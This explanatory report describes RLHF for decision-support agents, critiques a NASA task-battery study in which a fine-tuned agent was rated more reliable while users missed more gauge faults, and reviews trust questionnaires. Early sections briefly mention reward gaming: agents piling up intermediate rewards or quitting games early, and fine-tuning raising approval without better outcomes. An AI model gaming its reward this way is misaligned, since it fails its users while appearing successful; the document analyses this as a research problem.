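# What User Ratings Show About a Decision-Support Agent Fine-Tuned on Human Feedback

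## How a decision-support agent is fine-tuned on human feedback and then rated

A decision-support agent is a computer system that recommends actions to a person, or takes over parts of the person's task, while the person stays involved. For example, it might rank alarms for a control-room operator or take over one of a pilot's tasks when the workload rises. Developers usually produce a base agent from demonstrations, logged records or general training data, then fine-tune it on feedback from people. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare samples of the agent's behaviour, and developers train the agent towards the behaviour people preferred.

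To find out whether fine-tuning helped, researchers commonly have people work with the agent and then rate how reliable, competent and trustworthy it seemed. These ratings measure perceived reliability, which is how dependable users say the agent is. Actual reliability is how often the agent performs correctly over a stated set of situations. Whether ratings can be used as a substitute for measuring performance depends on what the developers trained the agent to do and what else the researchers recorded.

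### State, action, policy, reward and return

Suppose an adviser in the control room of a chemical plant recommends which alarm to handle first when several sound at once, since the operator can deal with only one at a time. The *state* is everything the adviser takes into account at a given moment, which here means the active alarms, the readings behind them, and what the operator is doing. The *action* is the recommendation, such as starting with the coolant alarm. The *policy* is the rule the adviser uses to choose an action in each state. A policy generally assigns probabilities to actions, so in a given state it might recommend the coolant alarm 80% of the time and the tank alarm 20%.

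After each recommendation the plant moves to a new state, and the adviser receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step just taken. Say it gets 1 point when the operator clears an alarm in time and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the total over the whole episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error search for a policy with a high expected return. For an adviser, the return matters more than any single reward, because clearing an easy alarm now can give the problem behind a dangerous one time to get worse.

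All of this presupposes a reward function. For the thermostat that Lambert (2025) uses as the introductory example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward fits in one line, +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The alarm adviser's reward is harder to write, because someone has to decide how many points to deduct for an unnecessary interruption and whether a nuisance alarm should count as much as a real one. A badly chosen reward can lead to unwanted behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that pile up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. RLHF replaces the hand-written reward with one that a model learns from people's judgements.

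### Collecting comparisons

The developers record short segments of the base agent's behaviour, show people two at a time, and ask which they prefer. For the alarm adviser, these could be two replays that start from the same alarms. The adviser sends the operator to the coolant first in replay A and to the tank first in replay B. If the person prefers A, the label records only "A over B". Many interfaces also let people choose a tie, which trainers commonly treat as a 50% chance of preferring each segment. Some also offer "cannot compare", and trainers drop the pairs that people mark this way.

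One such label carries little information, so the method needs many of them. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even teaching a robot to walk forward takes over 700 comparisons. They built an interface in which people compare groups of behaviours, and in their expert evaluation it yielded 86.7% more preferences than the pairwise method. They also observe that the standard procedure can be impractical when labellers need specialised expertise, as medical doctors do. This is normal in decision support, where the people qualified to judge advice are few and busy. Partly for such reasons, many studies of new RLHF algorithms use simulated feedback instead of feedback from real people, as Kaufmann and colleagues note.

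A label can also be interpreted in several ways. Standard training assumes that the labeller judges only what happened in the segment. A rival assumption is that people judge how good each decision was compared with the best one available. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that labels also depend on what the labeller believes the agent can do. In its example, a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or by a long detour inland. A labeller who expects flawless driving prefers the clip of the cliff road. Training then moves the car towards that road, and the car may go over the edge if it copies the clip imperfectly or drives badly afterwards, even though the labeller judged the clip itself sincerely and correctly. In a study, the same team primed participants to change their beliefs about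 the agent, and the participants' preferences shifted by a statistically significant amount.

### Fitting the reward model

From the labels the developers fit a reward model, a learned function r that gives each segment a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

P is the probability that a person picks A, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options, and e is a constant, about 2.718. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 95% when it is higher by 3. The formula therefore allows for inconsistent people. When A's score is higher by 1, about 27 labels in 100 should still favour B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) places the formula in a wider family of models, in which every option has a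 hidden reward that people perceive with random noise. A different assumption about the noise leads to a different formula.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), and it adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen replay one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen replay one point below. When a segment covers several recommendations, its score is the (discounted) sum of its steps' scores, so the model can learn which recommendations tend to occur in the replays people like.

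The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score therefore has no natural zero. Suppose the average score of the adviser's replays rises from 2 to 3 after fine-tuning. If the reward model is accurate, people would choose a replay that scores 3 over one that scores 2 about 73% of the time. We can't tell from the rise how many alarms the operator cleared. True utility, meaning how well the agent serves the user's actual goal as measured by outcomes, affects the fit only through the labellers' judgement.

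### Optimising the policy

The last step trains the policy to score well on the reward model while staying near the base agent. In its simplest form, for one recommendation at a time, the objective is:

maximise E[r(s, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbols are these:

- π is the policy in training, and π₀ is the policy of the base agent.
- s is a state, and a is the action that π chooses in it.
- r(s, a) is the reward model's score for that action in that state.
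- E is the average over many states and the actions π takes in them.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two policies spread their probabilities. It is zero when they are identical.
- β (beta) is a positive number that the developers choose. A larger β holds the policy closer to the base agent.

In practice, the penalty is often subtracted from each reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes the adjusted reward as r − β(log π − log π₀), where π and π₀ here are the probabilities that the policy in training and the base adviser give to the chosen action. Suppose there are two alarms, and the base adviser recommended the coolant alarm with probability 0.2, while the policy in training recommends it with probability 0.8. The ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39, so each coolant recommendation loses 0.14 points if β is 0.1, and 1.39 points if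 β is 1.

The choice of β has a larger effect than these deductions suggest. For a single choice between two actions, the exact solution to the objective multiplies the odds of an action by e^(gap/β), where the gap is its lead in reward. Raising the probability of the coolant alarm from 20% to 80% multiplies its odds by 16. With β = 1, that takes a reward gap of 2.77, which by the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to 94% of people preferring the coolant recommendation. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.28 is enough, so a preference shared by only 57% of labellers can produce the same shift to 80%.

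Developers penalise distance from the base agent because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of behaviour. Its scores for very different behaviour are unreliable, and fine-tuning can raise them without improving the agent's behaviour (over-optimisation). But the penalty doesn't account for danger. If the base agent neglects a rare but serious alarm, a large penalty weight β helps preserve that neglect.

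The method works somewhat differently for advisers than for chatbots. A chatbot's training episode is usually a single prompt and a single answer, and developers typically fit the reward model once. An adviser's recommendation changes which alarms sound next, so training has to maximise a return over many steps. The generic algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues describe accordingly runs in a loop in which the current policy generates new behaviour, people compare samples of it, developers refit the reward model, and training continues.

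### Corrections, ratings and logged interaction

Preference comparisons are only one way for people to influence an agent. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term RLHF broadly, for methods in which human feedback defines the agent's objective. They count critique, numerical scores, corrections, advice about actions, and comments in ordinary language as such feedback.

A *correction* occurs when the operator overrides the adviser and goes to the tank first. Trainers have treated corrections as demonstrations to imitate, as comparisons in which the corrected behaviour beats the original, or simply as signs that whatever came just before was bad. Corrections treated as comparisons can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry formula. Like all feedback that depends on vigilance, corrections are limited to the errors operators notice.

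A *rating* is a score for a single piece of behaviour, such as 4 out of 5 for one shift's advice. Ratings are quick to give and can carry more detail than a choice between two options. But the rater sees nothing to compare the behaviour with and has to keep the scale consistent from memory. Ratings also tend to depend on what the rater considers normal, so the same advice may get a 4 from someone used to a poor adviser and a 3 from someone used to a good one. Comparisons avoid much of this because the rater sees the alternative on the screen.

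Fine-tuning on logged interaction under a hand-written reward is a different method. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to assist people in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA simulation in which one person tracks a target, watches gauges, balances fuel tanks and answers radio calls at the same time. The agent chose which task, if any, to automate. It learned from records of earlier participants, and one version kept learning during the live session from the person it was helping. The researchers wrote the reward formula themselves, and participants' preferences never set the target. The formula subtracted points for gauges out of range, tracking error, bad fuel levels and late radio responses, added points for the opposites, and discouraged both idle humans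 and needless automation. Although the training used data from people throughout, it is not RLHF by the definition of Kaufmann and colleagues, who require human feedback to be the only source of truth about the objective.

User ratings should be interpreted differently depending on whether the developers optimised the agent for people's preferences or for a hand-written reward. Evaluators understandably group the two methods, since both start from a base agent, use data from people, run much the same learning algorithms and end with the same user questionnaire. If the developers optimised for preferences, a favourable questionnaire measures nearly the same thing as the training signal, and approval can rise without better outcomes. If they used a hand-written reward, nothing in the training pushed the agent to please anyone, so the ratings are a more independent observation. They still cannot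 reveal whether the designers gave the fuel tanks and the radio calls sensible weights. The agent is also likely to inherit labellers' misjudgements in the first case and designers' omissions in the second.

### The usual user study

Singh and colleagues evaluated their agents in a way typical of the field. Nineteen participants each had 15 minutes of training on the simulation and then two sessions of 52.5 minutes. They worked with an agent that followed fixed rules in one session and a learned agent in the other. The researchers randomly chose whether each participant's learned agent was the version trained beforehand or the one that kept fine-tuning. They also randomised the order of the sessions, since people improve with practice and tire with time. Each session had seven blocks of low, normal or excessive workload, and after every block the participants rated trust, effort and smoothness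 of teamwork from 1 to 5.

After the sessions, users filled out longer questionnaires. One covered trust in automation, with items on whether the agent works reliably and whether the user can rely on it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) assessed workload, including mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and the user's own sense of how well the task went. A third scale covered fluency, meaning how smoothly the user and the agent work together. The software also logged tracking error, response times and failures. The questionnaires' validity depends on whether these scales measure what they are meant to measure.

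Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is the behaviour of following the agent's advice or leaving a task to it. A person can report high trust and still double-check everything, or report doubts and follow the advice because there is no time to think. Researchers who want to know about reliance therefore have to log what users do.

Other studies vary this design. In *NestRL* (2026), 25 people played a short cooperative cooking game with two different agents, two rounds of five episodes with each. Afterwards they rated the workload, the team's success and how well the agent had adapted to them. The team success rating is therefore the players' impression of their performance, not a measurement of it. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) collected data from 119 participants and reports both a team score from the task and ratings of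 fluency, trust and workload. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of two comparison agents, but the pairwise differences it reports for fluency and trust are against only one of them. The score and the ratings also come from different groups of people, because the researchers removed inactive participants from the score data and dropped the survey answers of those who failed trap questions.

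### Three claims and the measurements they need

People may cite a study of this kind for any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Measurement it needs |
|---|---|
| Users like the fine-tuned agent more | Ratings of the base and the fine-tuned agent, or direct choices between them, after comparable tasks and preferably without users knowing which agent is which |
| The user and the agent perform better together | Task outcomes that do not pass through the user's opinion, such as alarms cleared in time, errors or team score, with the base agent on the same tasks as the comparison |
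| The agent is safer | The frequency and severity of harmful errors over a stated set of situations, including rare and demanding ones, together with a record of whether users caught the errors |

In the control room, operators' opinions of the adviser can differ from its effect on the plant. If fine-tuning made the adviser recommend whichever alarm the operator was about to handle anyway, operators might well find it more competent and more pleasant to work with, but the plant would run exactly as before. If fine-tuning instead made it interrupt for a coolant fault that occurs twice a year, operators could find it irritating and their average speed might drop a little, but the plant would be safer.

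Better joint performance does not establish the safety claim either, because average performance on ordinary tasks can improve while rare errors become worse. Short sessions make those errors hard to see. If an adviser gives a dangerous recommendation once in 500 and a session contains 50 recommendations, about nine in ten participants will fill in the trust scale without having seen a dangerous one. Researchers can address this by planting the hazard deliberately. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one RLHF project whose evaluation combined scripted probe tasks, a standard test suite that people scored, and free interaction with the agent.

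## A study in which the fine-tuned agent was rated most reliable but performed unevenly

In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, users of the fine-tuned agent gave it an average of 3.9 out of 5 on the statement "The AI works reliably", while users of the base agent gave theirs 3.11. Users of the fine-tuned agent did better on radio calls, but they failed on about 27% of the faults on their gauges and warning lights, compared with 16% for users of the base agent. The researchers also asked for ratings during the sessions, and in those users rated the base agent higher.

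The experiment is relevant to RLHF only by analogy, because it fine-tuned the agent using data from the live session and a hand-written reward, not preference comparisons. The relevant similarity is that users judged the result by questionnaire. The reward did not include user approval, so the mismatch between ratings and performance arose without any training pressure to please the user.

### Four tasks at once

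NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery dates from 1992. *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*, the report on the original version, describes tasks that resemble what aircrew do in flight but that non-pilots can also perform. NASA's *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)*, the catalogue entry for the current software, states that each task can run manually or automatically. This makes the battery convenient for studying an agent that takes over part of a person's work.

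Participants had four jobs on one screen:

- Tracking: keep a crosshair on a moving target with a joystick. The score is the error in pixels.
- System monitoring: watch four gauges and two lights, and reset any that go out of range.
- Resource management: adjust pumps so that two fuel tanks stay between 2,000 and 3,000 units.
- Communications: listen to spoken commands and change radio settings accordingly.

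The researchers modified the software so that an agent could take over any one of these tasks. A status bar turned red when a task needed attention, grey when its readings were in range, and green when the agent was running it. All three agents ran a task equally well, and almost perfectly, once they had taken it over, but they differed in which task they took and when. The statement "The AI works reliably" was therefore ambiguous. A user could agree with it because automated tasks ran almost without error, even if the agent often picked the wrong task.

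Each session had seven blocks, with workload set to high, low, high, normal, low, normal and high, in that order. The low-workload blocks had no radio calls. Most of the events that could go wrong came in the high-workload blocks, so the overall failure rates below are close to the high-workload rates.

### Three agents and two groups of users

The rule-based agent estimated the user's workload from sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. It stepped in only when the estimate showed overload, and then automated the task farthest from the one the user was working on.

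The base agent was trained by offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns entirely from logged records, in this case from nine people in an earlier study. *Human-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Human-Robot Teaming* (Singh, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Rochester Institute of Technology, presents offline training as a way round the difficulty of collecting data from people in real time. The team chose the agent's reward formula and its inputs, which were task information and physiological signals, by off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would do from data that another policy produced. By the team's own measure, task information accounted for about three quarters of the agent's reliance on its inputs, and physiological signals for about one quarter.

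The fine-tuned agent started from the base policy and kept training during the session. By the time users rated it in the questionnaire, it may have behaved quite differently from how it did at the start.

All 19 participants used the rule-based agent in one session. In the other session, nine used the base agent and ten used the fine-tuned one. This split follows from the published averages, which are multiples of one ninth for the base agent and one tenth for the fine-tuned agent. Nobody used both the base and fine-tuned agents, so any comparison between them also compares two small groups of people.

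### Better on the radio, worse on the gauges

Lower is better on every line of this table.

| Measure | Rule-based | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error (pixels) | 26.18 | 24.10 | 24.73 |
| System monitoring, response time (seconds) | 12.36 | 9.12 | 16.99 |
| System monitoring, failures | 19.45% | 15.56% | 26.57% |
| Resource management, failures | 5.41% | 10.23% | 11.09% |
| Communications, response time (seconds) | 14.57 | 14.81 | 13.44 |
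| Communications, failures | 24.40% | 25.54% | 18.05% |

The base and fine-tuned agents differ most in system monitoring, and the difference holds at every workload. Users with the base agent had no failures in the low-workload blocks and a 16.59% failure rate in the high-workload ones, compared with 10% and 27.24% for users with the fine-tuned agent. The advantage on the radio also holds at both workloads that had calls, at 7.27% against 12.12% under normal load and 19.85% against 27.78% under high load. On the fuel tanks, the two learned agents hardly differ, and users failed about half as often with the simple rules.

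Oddly, on both system monitoring and communications, users had the most failures with the agent that automated the task most often and the fewest with the agent that automated it least often. The fine-tuned agent automated monitoring the most and communications the least. The base agent did the reverse, leaving monitoring mostly to the user.

Singh and colleagues attribute this to timing, suggesting that a few well-timed interventions help more than many badly timed ones. Another possibility is that users stopped watching the gauges after the agent had handled them for a while, and missed faults once it moved on to another task. Either way, the fine-tuned agent's best result came on the task it most often left to the human. It may have helped there by relieving the user of something else, or by staying out of the way.

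The published test statistics don't support the paper's claim that the base and fine-tuned agents differed significantly on tracking, monitoring and communications. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every user of one agent with every user of the other. Nine people used one agent and ten used the other, which makes 90 pairs, and the statistic U counts the pairs in which a given side has the higher value. U would be around 45 if the agents were equivalent, and it has to be 20 or lower, or 70 or higher, to reach the usual 5% threshold. The published values are 64 for tracking error, 31 for monitoring response time, 64 for monitoring failures, 49 for communications response time and 64.5 for communications failures. The paper reports p < 0.005 for the U of 49, even though that value is close to an even split.

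The paper's separate tests of how often each agent automated each task fit groups of 19, nine and ten, so the problem seems to be in the significance levels for task performance. The averages are still the best available estimates. But the gap in monitoring failures is only about as large as the typical spread between users of the same agent, the gap in communications failures is about half that, and the gap on the fuel tanks is negligible.

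Singh and colleagues report each task separately and give no total reward for the live sessions. The fine-tuned agent's objective was to raise that total, in which gauges, fuel, tracking and radio calls each had a weight. Without that figure, it is unclear whether the agent's gains on radio calls made up for its losses on the gauges or its total reward fell.

### Ratings during the session and after it

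The first three rows of this table are averages of the ratings participants gave after each block. The other rows come from the longer questionnaires at the end of the session.

| Rating | Rule-based | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| During: trust (1–5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| During: smoothness (1–5) | 3.09 | 3.40 | 3.06 |
| During: effort (1–5, lower is better) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| After: "The AI works reliably" (1–5) | 3.52 | 3.11 | 3.9 |
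| After: "I can rely on the AI" (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.66 | 4.0 |
| After: "I trust the AI" (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.4 |
| After: "An AI malfunction is likely" (1–5, lower is better) | 3.15 | 2.33 | 3.0 |
| After: team worked fluently together (1–7) | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.2 |
| After: NASA-TLX workload (0–100, lower is better) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |

During the sessions, the base agent had the best ratings for trust, smoothness and effort. Afterwards, the fine-tuned agent led on most of the trust and fluency items, and the base agent was rated below even the rule-based agent for working reliably. But users of the fine-tuned agent reported the most effort both times, and their NASA-TLX scores for mental, physical and time demands, effort and frustration were higher than those of the base agent's users. They therefore still remembered the session as hard work when they gave the agent higher ratings for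 reliability and fluency.

Part of the conflict over trust comes from comparing different questions. During the session, users rated their level of trust. The closest questionnaire item is "I trust the AI", on which all three agents scored within a tenth of a point of each other. The fine-tuned agent's 0.34-point deficit had disappeared by then, but it had not become a notable lead. The agent's clear leads were on other items, such as working reliably and being able to take over complicated tasks (4.5 against 4.11). The fluency ratings conflict more directly, since the two questions are nearly the same. Users of the fine-tuned agent gave lower ratings than users of the base agent when asked seven times during the session how smoothly things were going, but higher ratings when asked once at the end whether the team had worked fluently.

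The negatively worded items also don't consistently show higher trust in the fine-tuned agent. Four of them concern the agent itself. Users of the fine-tuned agent agreed more than users of the base agent that a malfunction was likely, that the agent might make sporadic errors (3.3 against 3.22) and that it reacted unpredictably (3.5 against 3.22). They gave a more favourable answer only on the difficulty of telling what the agent would do next (3.9 against 4.44). Singh and colleagues write that the gains in trust were especially notable on negatively framed items. This is true of three of the four items when the fine-tuned agent is compared with the rule-based agent, but of only one when it is compared with the base agent, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of fine-tuning.

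The fine-tuned agent's lead shrinks when the questionnaire's six items on reliability and competence are scored together. Two of the items are negative. With those reverse-scored, so that a 2 counts as a 4, the fine-tuned agent averages 3.65, the base agent 3.41 and the rule-based agent 3.35. The fine-tuned agent leads by 0.24 points, compared with 0.79 on the single item about working reliably. With so few raters, the margin of error around any of these differences is wide.

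The paper draws two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. When discussing the questionnaires, the researchers write that fine-tuning "does enhance trust", but in the closing section they write that agents of the base type "consistently outperform rule-based and fine-tuned alternatives" on trust, workload and fluency. The first conclusion matches the questionnaires, while the second matches the ratings the same people gave between blocks during the sessions and, among the questionnaire results, only those on workload. Quoting either conclusion alone can therefore make the study seem to support or undermine fine-tuning. The data support a narrower conclusion, that users of the fine-tuned agent reported less trust and smoothness while they worked, more reliability and fluency afterward, and more effort both times.

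### Why the later ratings might differ

Memory is the obvious possible explanation, since a questionnaire at the end asks people to judge a whole session from what they recall. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) found that ratings taken after a run did not show the trust people had lost when a robot became unreliable early on. The fine-tuned agent could have benefited from this, because it was still adapting in the early blocks. If it started badly and improved, the average of the seven ratings would include the bad start, while the questionnaire would mostly reflect the better finish.

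The researchers have the data to check this explanation. The first, third and seventh blocks all had high workload, so if the explanation is right, trust should rise and failures should fall across those three. The published averages combine the three blocks, so they can't show whether this happened. But the averages do count against a simpler version of the explanation, in which people just remember the last block. That block had high workload, and at high workload the fine-tuned agent had the lowest smoothness rating of the three agents, 2.67 against 3.07 for the base agent and 2.81 for the rule-based one.

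Retrospective ratings don't normally reverse a ranking either. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people do 40 trials of a picture-recognition task with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants rated their trust after every trial and completed two trust questionnaires at the end. After the last trial, the average ratings for the 70%, 80% and 90% aids were 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 out of 100. The corresponding scores were 50.6, 54.1 and 64.9 on one questionnaire and 53.3, 55.9 and 72.1 on the other. The gap between the 70% and 80% aids was smaller on the questionnaires, but all three aids were still in the right order.

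Raters there could judge the aid much more easily. Its reliability stayed the same throughout, and the software showed after each trial whether the person's final answer was correct. Someone handling four tasks at once gets no such feedback on the agent and has to work out alone whether it should have taken the gauges instead of the joystick. Yang and colleagues found that, even with clear feedback, changes in people's trust depended on more than whether the aid was correct. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when the user followed it and got the answer wrong, but by 3.7 when the user ignored it and got the answer right.

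Another explanation is that users mistook activity for competence. The fine-tuned agent was active on the gauges, and the status bar showed this in green. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 326 people watched videos of a robot arm meant to put a plastic bottle in the bin, and bet real money on whether it would succeed the next time. Their confidence, on a scale from −5 to 5, dropped by 3.40 points after the arm fumbled the bottle and by 2.46 after it froze. It dropped by only 0.67 when the arm smoothly binned a stapler instead, and not at all when it binned a reusable thermos, which 42% of viewers took for a success. The overall difference between types of failure narrowly missed the team's threshold for strong evidence. Still, the pattern suggests that people forgive an agent that smoothly does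 the wrong thing, such as automating the wrong task in a simulator.

A study on a version of the same task battery gives this idea less support. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 US Army aviators under four conditions. These differed in whether the display showed what the automation was doing and why, and in whether the pilot or the system decided on the handover. Showing the automation's state raised workload and did not by itself raise trust. Trust depended mainly on whether pilots could choose to hand a task over. More visible automation could therefore help explain why the fine-tuned agent's users reported more effort, but it does not explain well why they rated the agent as more reliable.

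The activity explanation also has a problem with timing. If a busy agent looks competent, it should look competent during the session too, when users can see its activity on the screen, but that is when the fine-tuned agent did worse than the base agent. The logs could help test this explanation because they record how often the agent took over or switched tasks for each user. The researchers could control for performance and check whether the users with the busiest agents gave the highest ratings.

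People may also rate an agent more highly for its manner. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared two versions of a talking robot that helped people solve puzzles. One answered only direct questions. The other also offered help and encouragement when it inferred that the person was stuck or frustrated. As long as communication worked, people trusted the responsive robot more afterwards, although overall task accuracy did not reliably differ. The study was a small pilot, and dropouts disturbed the random assignment. The fine-tuned agent only took over tasks and did not offer encouragement in conversation, but it adjusted to its user. Its users agreed more strongly than the base agent's users that their agent was committed to the team's success (5.7 against 5.0 out of 7), which is consistent with their finding it responsive.

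The radio task may also help explain the ratings. A spoken command is hard to ignore, and a person who misses one may well know it, whereas a gauge in the agent's care can drift out of range and back without the user noticing. Users could have based their ratings on the radio calls they remembered handling well, and credited the fine-tuned agent even though it left most of those calls to them. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, found that people's trust was tied more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

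If the radio explains the ratings, users with few communications failures should have rated the agent as more reliable, and their monitoring failures should have made little difference. The researchers can also check this, although a correlation based on ten users would be imprecise. Users' ratings of their own performance offer only weak support. On the NASA-TLX, where a lower score means better performance, the fine-tuned agent's users rated themselves at 30.0 and the base agent's users at 34.4. Users of the rule-based agent rated themselves best, at 25.5, but did not give their agent the highest ratings.

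The remaining explanation is that the ten people who got the fine-tuned agent differed from the nine who got the base agent. Two of the three questionnaire items about automation in general give this some support. The fine-tuned group agreed more that automated systems generally work well (4.0 against 3.66) and that they would rather trust an AI than mistrust it (3.8 against 3.55). On the third item, they agreed very slightly more that people need to be careful with unfamiliar automated systems (4.4 against 4.33). Participants answered these items after the session, so a good experience may have influenced their answers. Yang and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring people's general readiness to trust machines beforehand. In their study, each extra point of readiness went with about 0.4 points more trust in the final questionnaires. At that rate, a gap of 0.34 points in general attitude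 would account for roughly 0.13 of the 0.79-point difference in ratings of working reliably, leaving most of it unexplained.

The groups may have differed in how readily they agree with statements. This would explain why the fine-tuned group agreed more both that the agent worked reliably and that it was likely to malfunction. It would also explain why the order changed on the trust and fluency questionnaires, where participants rate their agreement, but not on the NASA-TLX, where they rate amounts. However, it doesn't explain why the same group agreed less that the robot was unintelligent (2.7 against 3.22). A more general tendency to give high marks fits the results even less well, since it should also have raised the trust ratings during the session.

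Every participant also rated the rule-based agent, but the published tables average those ratings over all 19 people. Splitting them by group would show whether the ten users of the fine-tuned agent were just as generous to the rule-based one. If they also gave it about 3.9 for working reliably, most of the apparent effect of fine-tuning would disappear. If they gave it the same 3.5 as everyone else, the higher ratings would more likely be due to the agent than to the people rating it. Subtracting each person's rating of the rule-based agent from their rating of the learned agent would remove stable scoring habits, and the same subtraction works for failure rates.

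It would not remove every difference between the groups. Some people may especially like adaptive agents, and some may have had the learned agent second, after 52.5 minutes of practice. With groups of nine and ten, random assignment can easily leave such differences unbalanced. Vogl and colleagues had each of their 24 aviators work under all four conditions, so every comparison was within the same person. This study could have done the same by giving each participant both the base and the fine-tuned agent, in random order and without saying which was which.

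## What a trust questionnaire measures

In the NASA simulation, the fine-tuned agent had its clearest lead over the base agent on the statement "The AI works reliably", which comes from a published questionnaire, with "AI" in place of "system". Such questionnaires record what users believe about an agent. Researchers have tested them on large samples and compared the scores with behaviour to find out whether those beliefs match the agent's performance, or what users do with its advice.

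### How the main scales are built and scored

Moritz Körber published the Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA) in 2019. Körber narrowed 57 candidate statements to 19, which people usually rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover the system's reliability and competence, how predictable and understandable it is, the user's familiarity with similar systems, the developers' intentions, the user's general readiness to trust automation, and trust in the system itself.

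The reliability and competence subscale has six statements. Four are positive: the system works reliably, it interprets situations correctly, it can take over complicated tasks, and the user is confident about its capabilities. Two are negative: a malfunction is likely, and the system might make sporadic errors. Researchers reverse the negative answers by subtracting each from 6, then average all six. Someone who gives 4 to each positive statement, 2 to the statement about malfunction and 3 to the one about sporadic errors scores (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 3) / 6, or 3.83.

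The score does not correspond to a fixed success rate. A user who knows an adviser's error rate could reasonably agree that it "might make sporadic errors" whether that rate is one in 500 recommendations or one in five.

Körber defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions because one expects it to do something important, whether or not one can monitor it or step in. None of the six reliability statements mentions vulnerability. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), from the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human–robot interaction research, reports that the TiA met 8 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. Its reviewers judged that the final statements do not capture trust as Körber defined it. They also found that there were too few respondents for the number of initial statements and that there was no follow-up test of how the statements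 group together.

The questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000 is the most widely used in research on trust in AI. It has 12 statements, and people rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Many researchers reverse the distrust answers and average all 12, while others compute separate scores for trust and distrust. Jian's team derived the statements from clusters of words that people associated with trust. *Trust in Automation* (2025), the HRI Scale Database's entry on this scale, says that the team did not report how it turned the words into statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements themselves.

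The Jian scale's twelve statements are too many to answer every few minutes, so *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) introduced a three-item version, the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS). Its statements express confidence in the AI, a belief that it is reliable, and trust in it. Users rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. The researchers picked statements whose ratings agreed closely with those on the rest of the Jian scale and with people's stated intentions to use the system.

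### Why a consistent scale can miss actual reliability

Reverse-worded statements help correct for people who agree with whatever they read. Someone who marks 5 on all six reliability statements of the TiA scores 3.67 after reversal. The correction is incomplete because the subscale has four positive statements and only two negative ones. With equal numbers of each, that person would score 3, the midpoint.

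Internal consistency is the degree to which people who score high on one statement also score high on the others. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha. If the answers to each statement are about equally spread out, it is approximately

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Researchers generally regard values above 0.8 as good. In one of its studies, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports an alpha of 0.95 for the 12 statements and 0.97 for the three. By the formula, the average correlation is about 0.61 in the long version and 0.92 in the short one. The three statements therefore come close to asking the same question three times. This makes the scale efficient, but a high alpha here is not evidence that it covers several aspects of trust.

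Psychologists call this property the "reliability" of a questionnaire, but it is unrelated to the reliability of the agent, because alpha depends only on the answers. Suppose 100 operators work with the same alarm adviser on the same alarms, so the adviser is equally reliable for all of them. If some operators like automation and others dislike it, those who like it will give higher marks on every statement. Alpha will then be high, even though all the variation comes from the operators.

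Construct validity is how well a scale measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers test it by checking whether answers group as the theory predicts, whether scores correlate with scores on related scales, and whether scores change when researchers change what the scale is meant to measure. A trust scale that passes all these tests still may not track an agent's actual reliability, because trust is a belief that can be wrong, and a valid scale should give a high score when a user trusts an unreliable agent.

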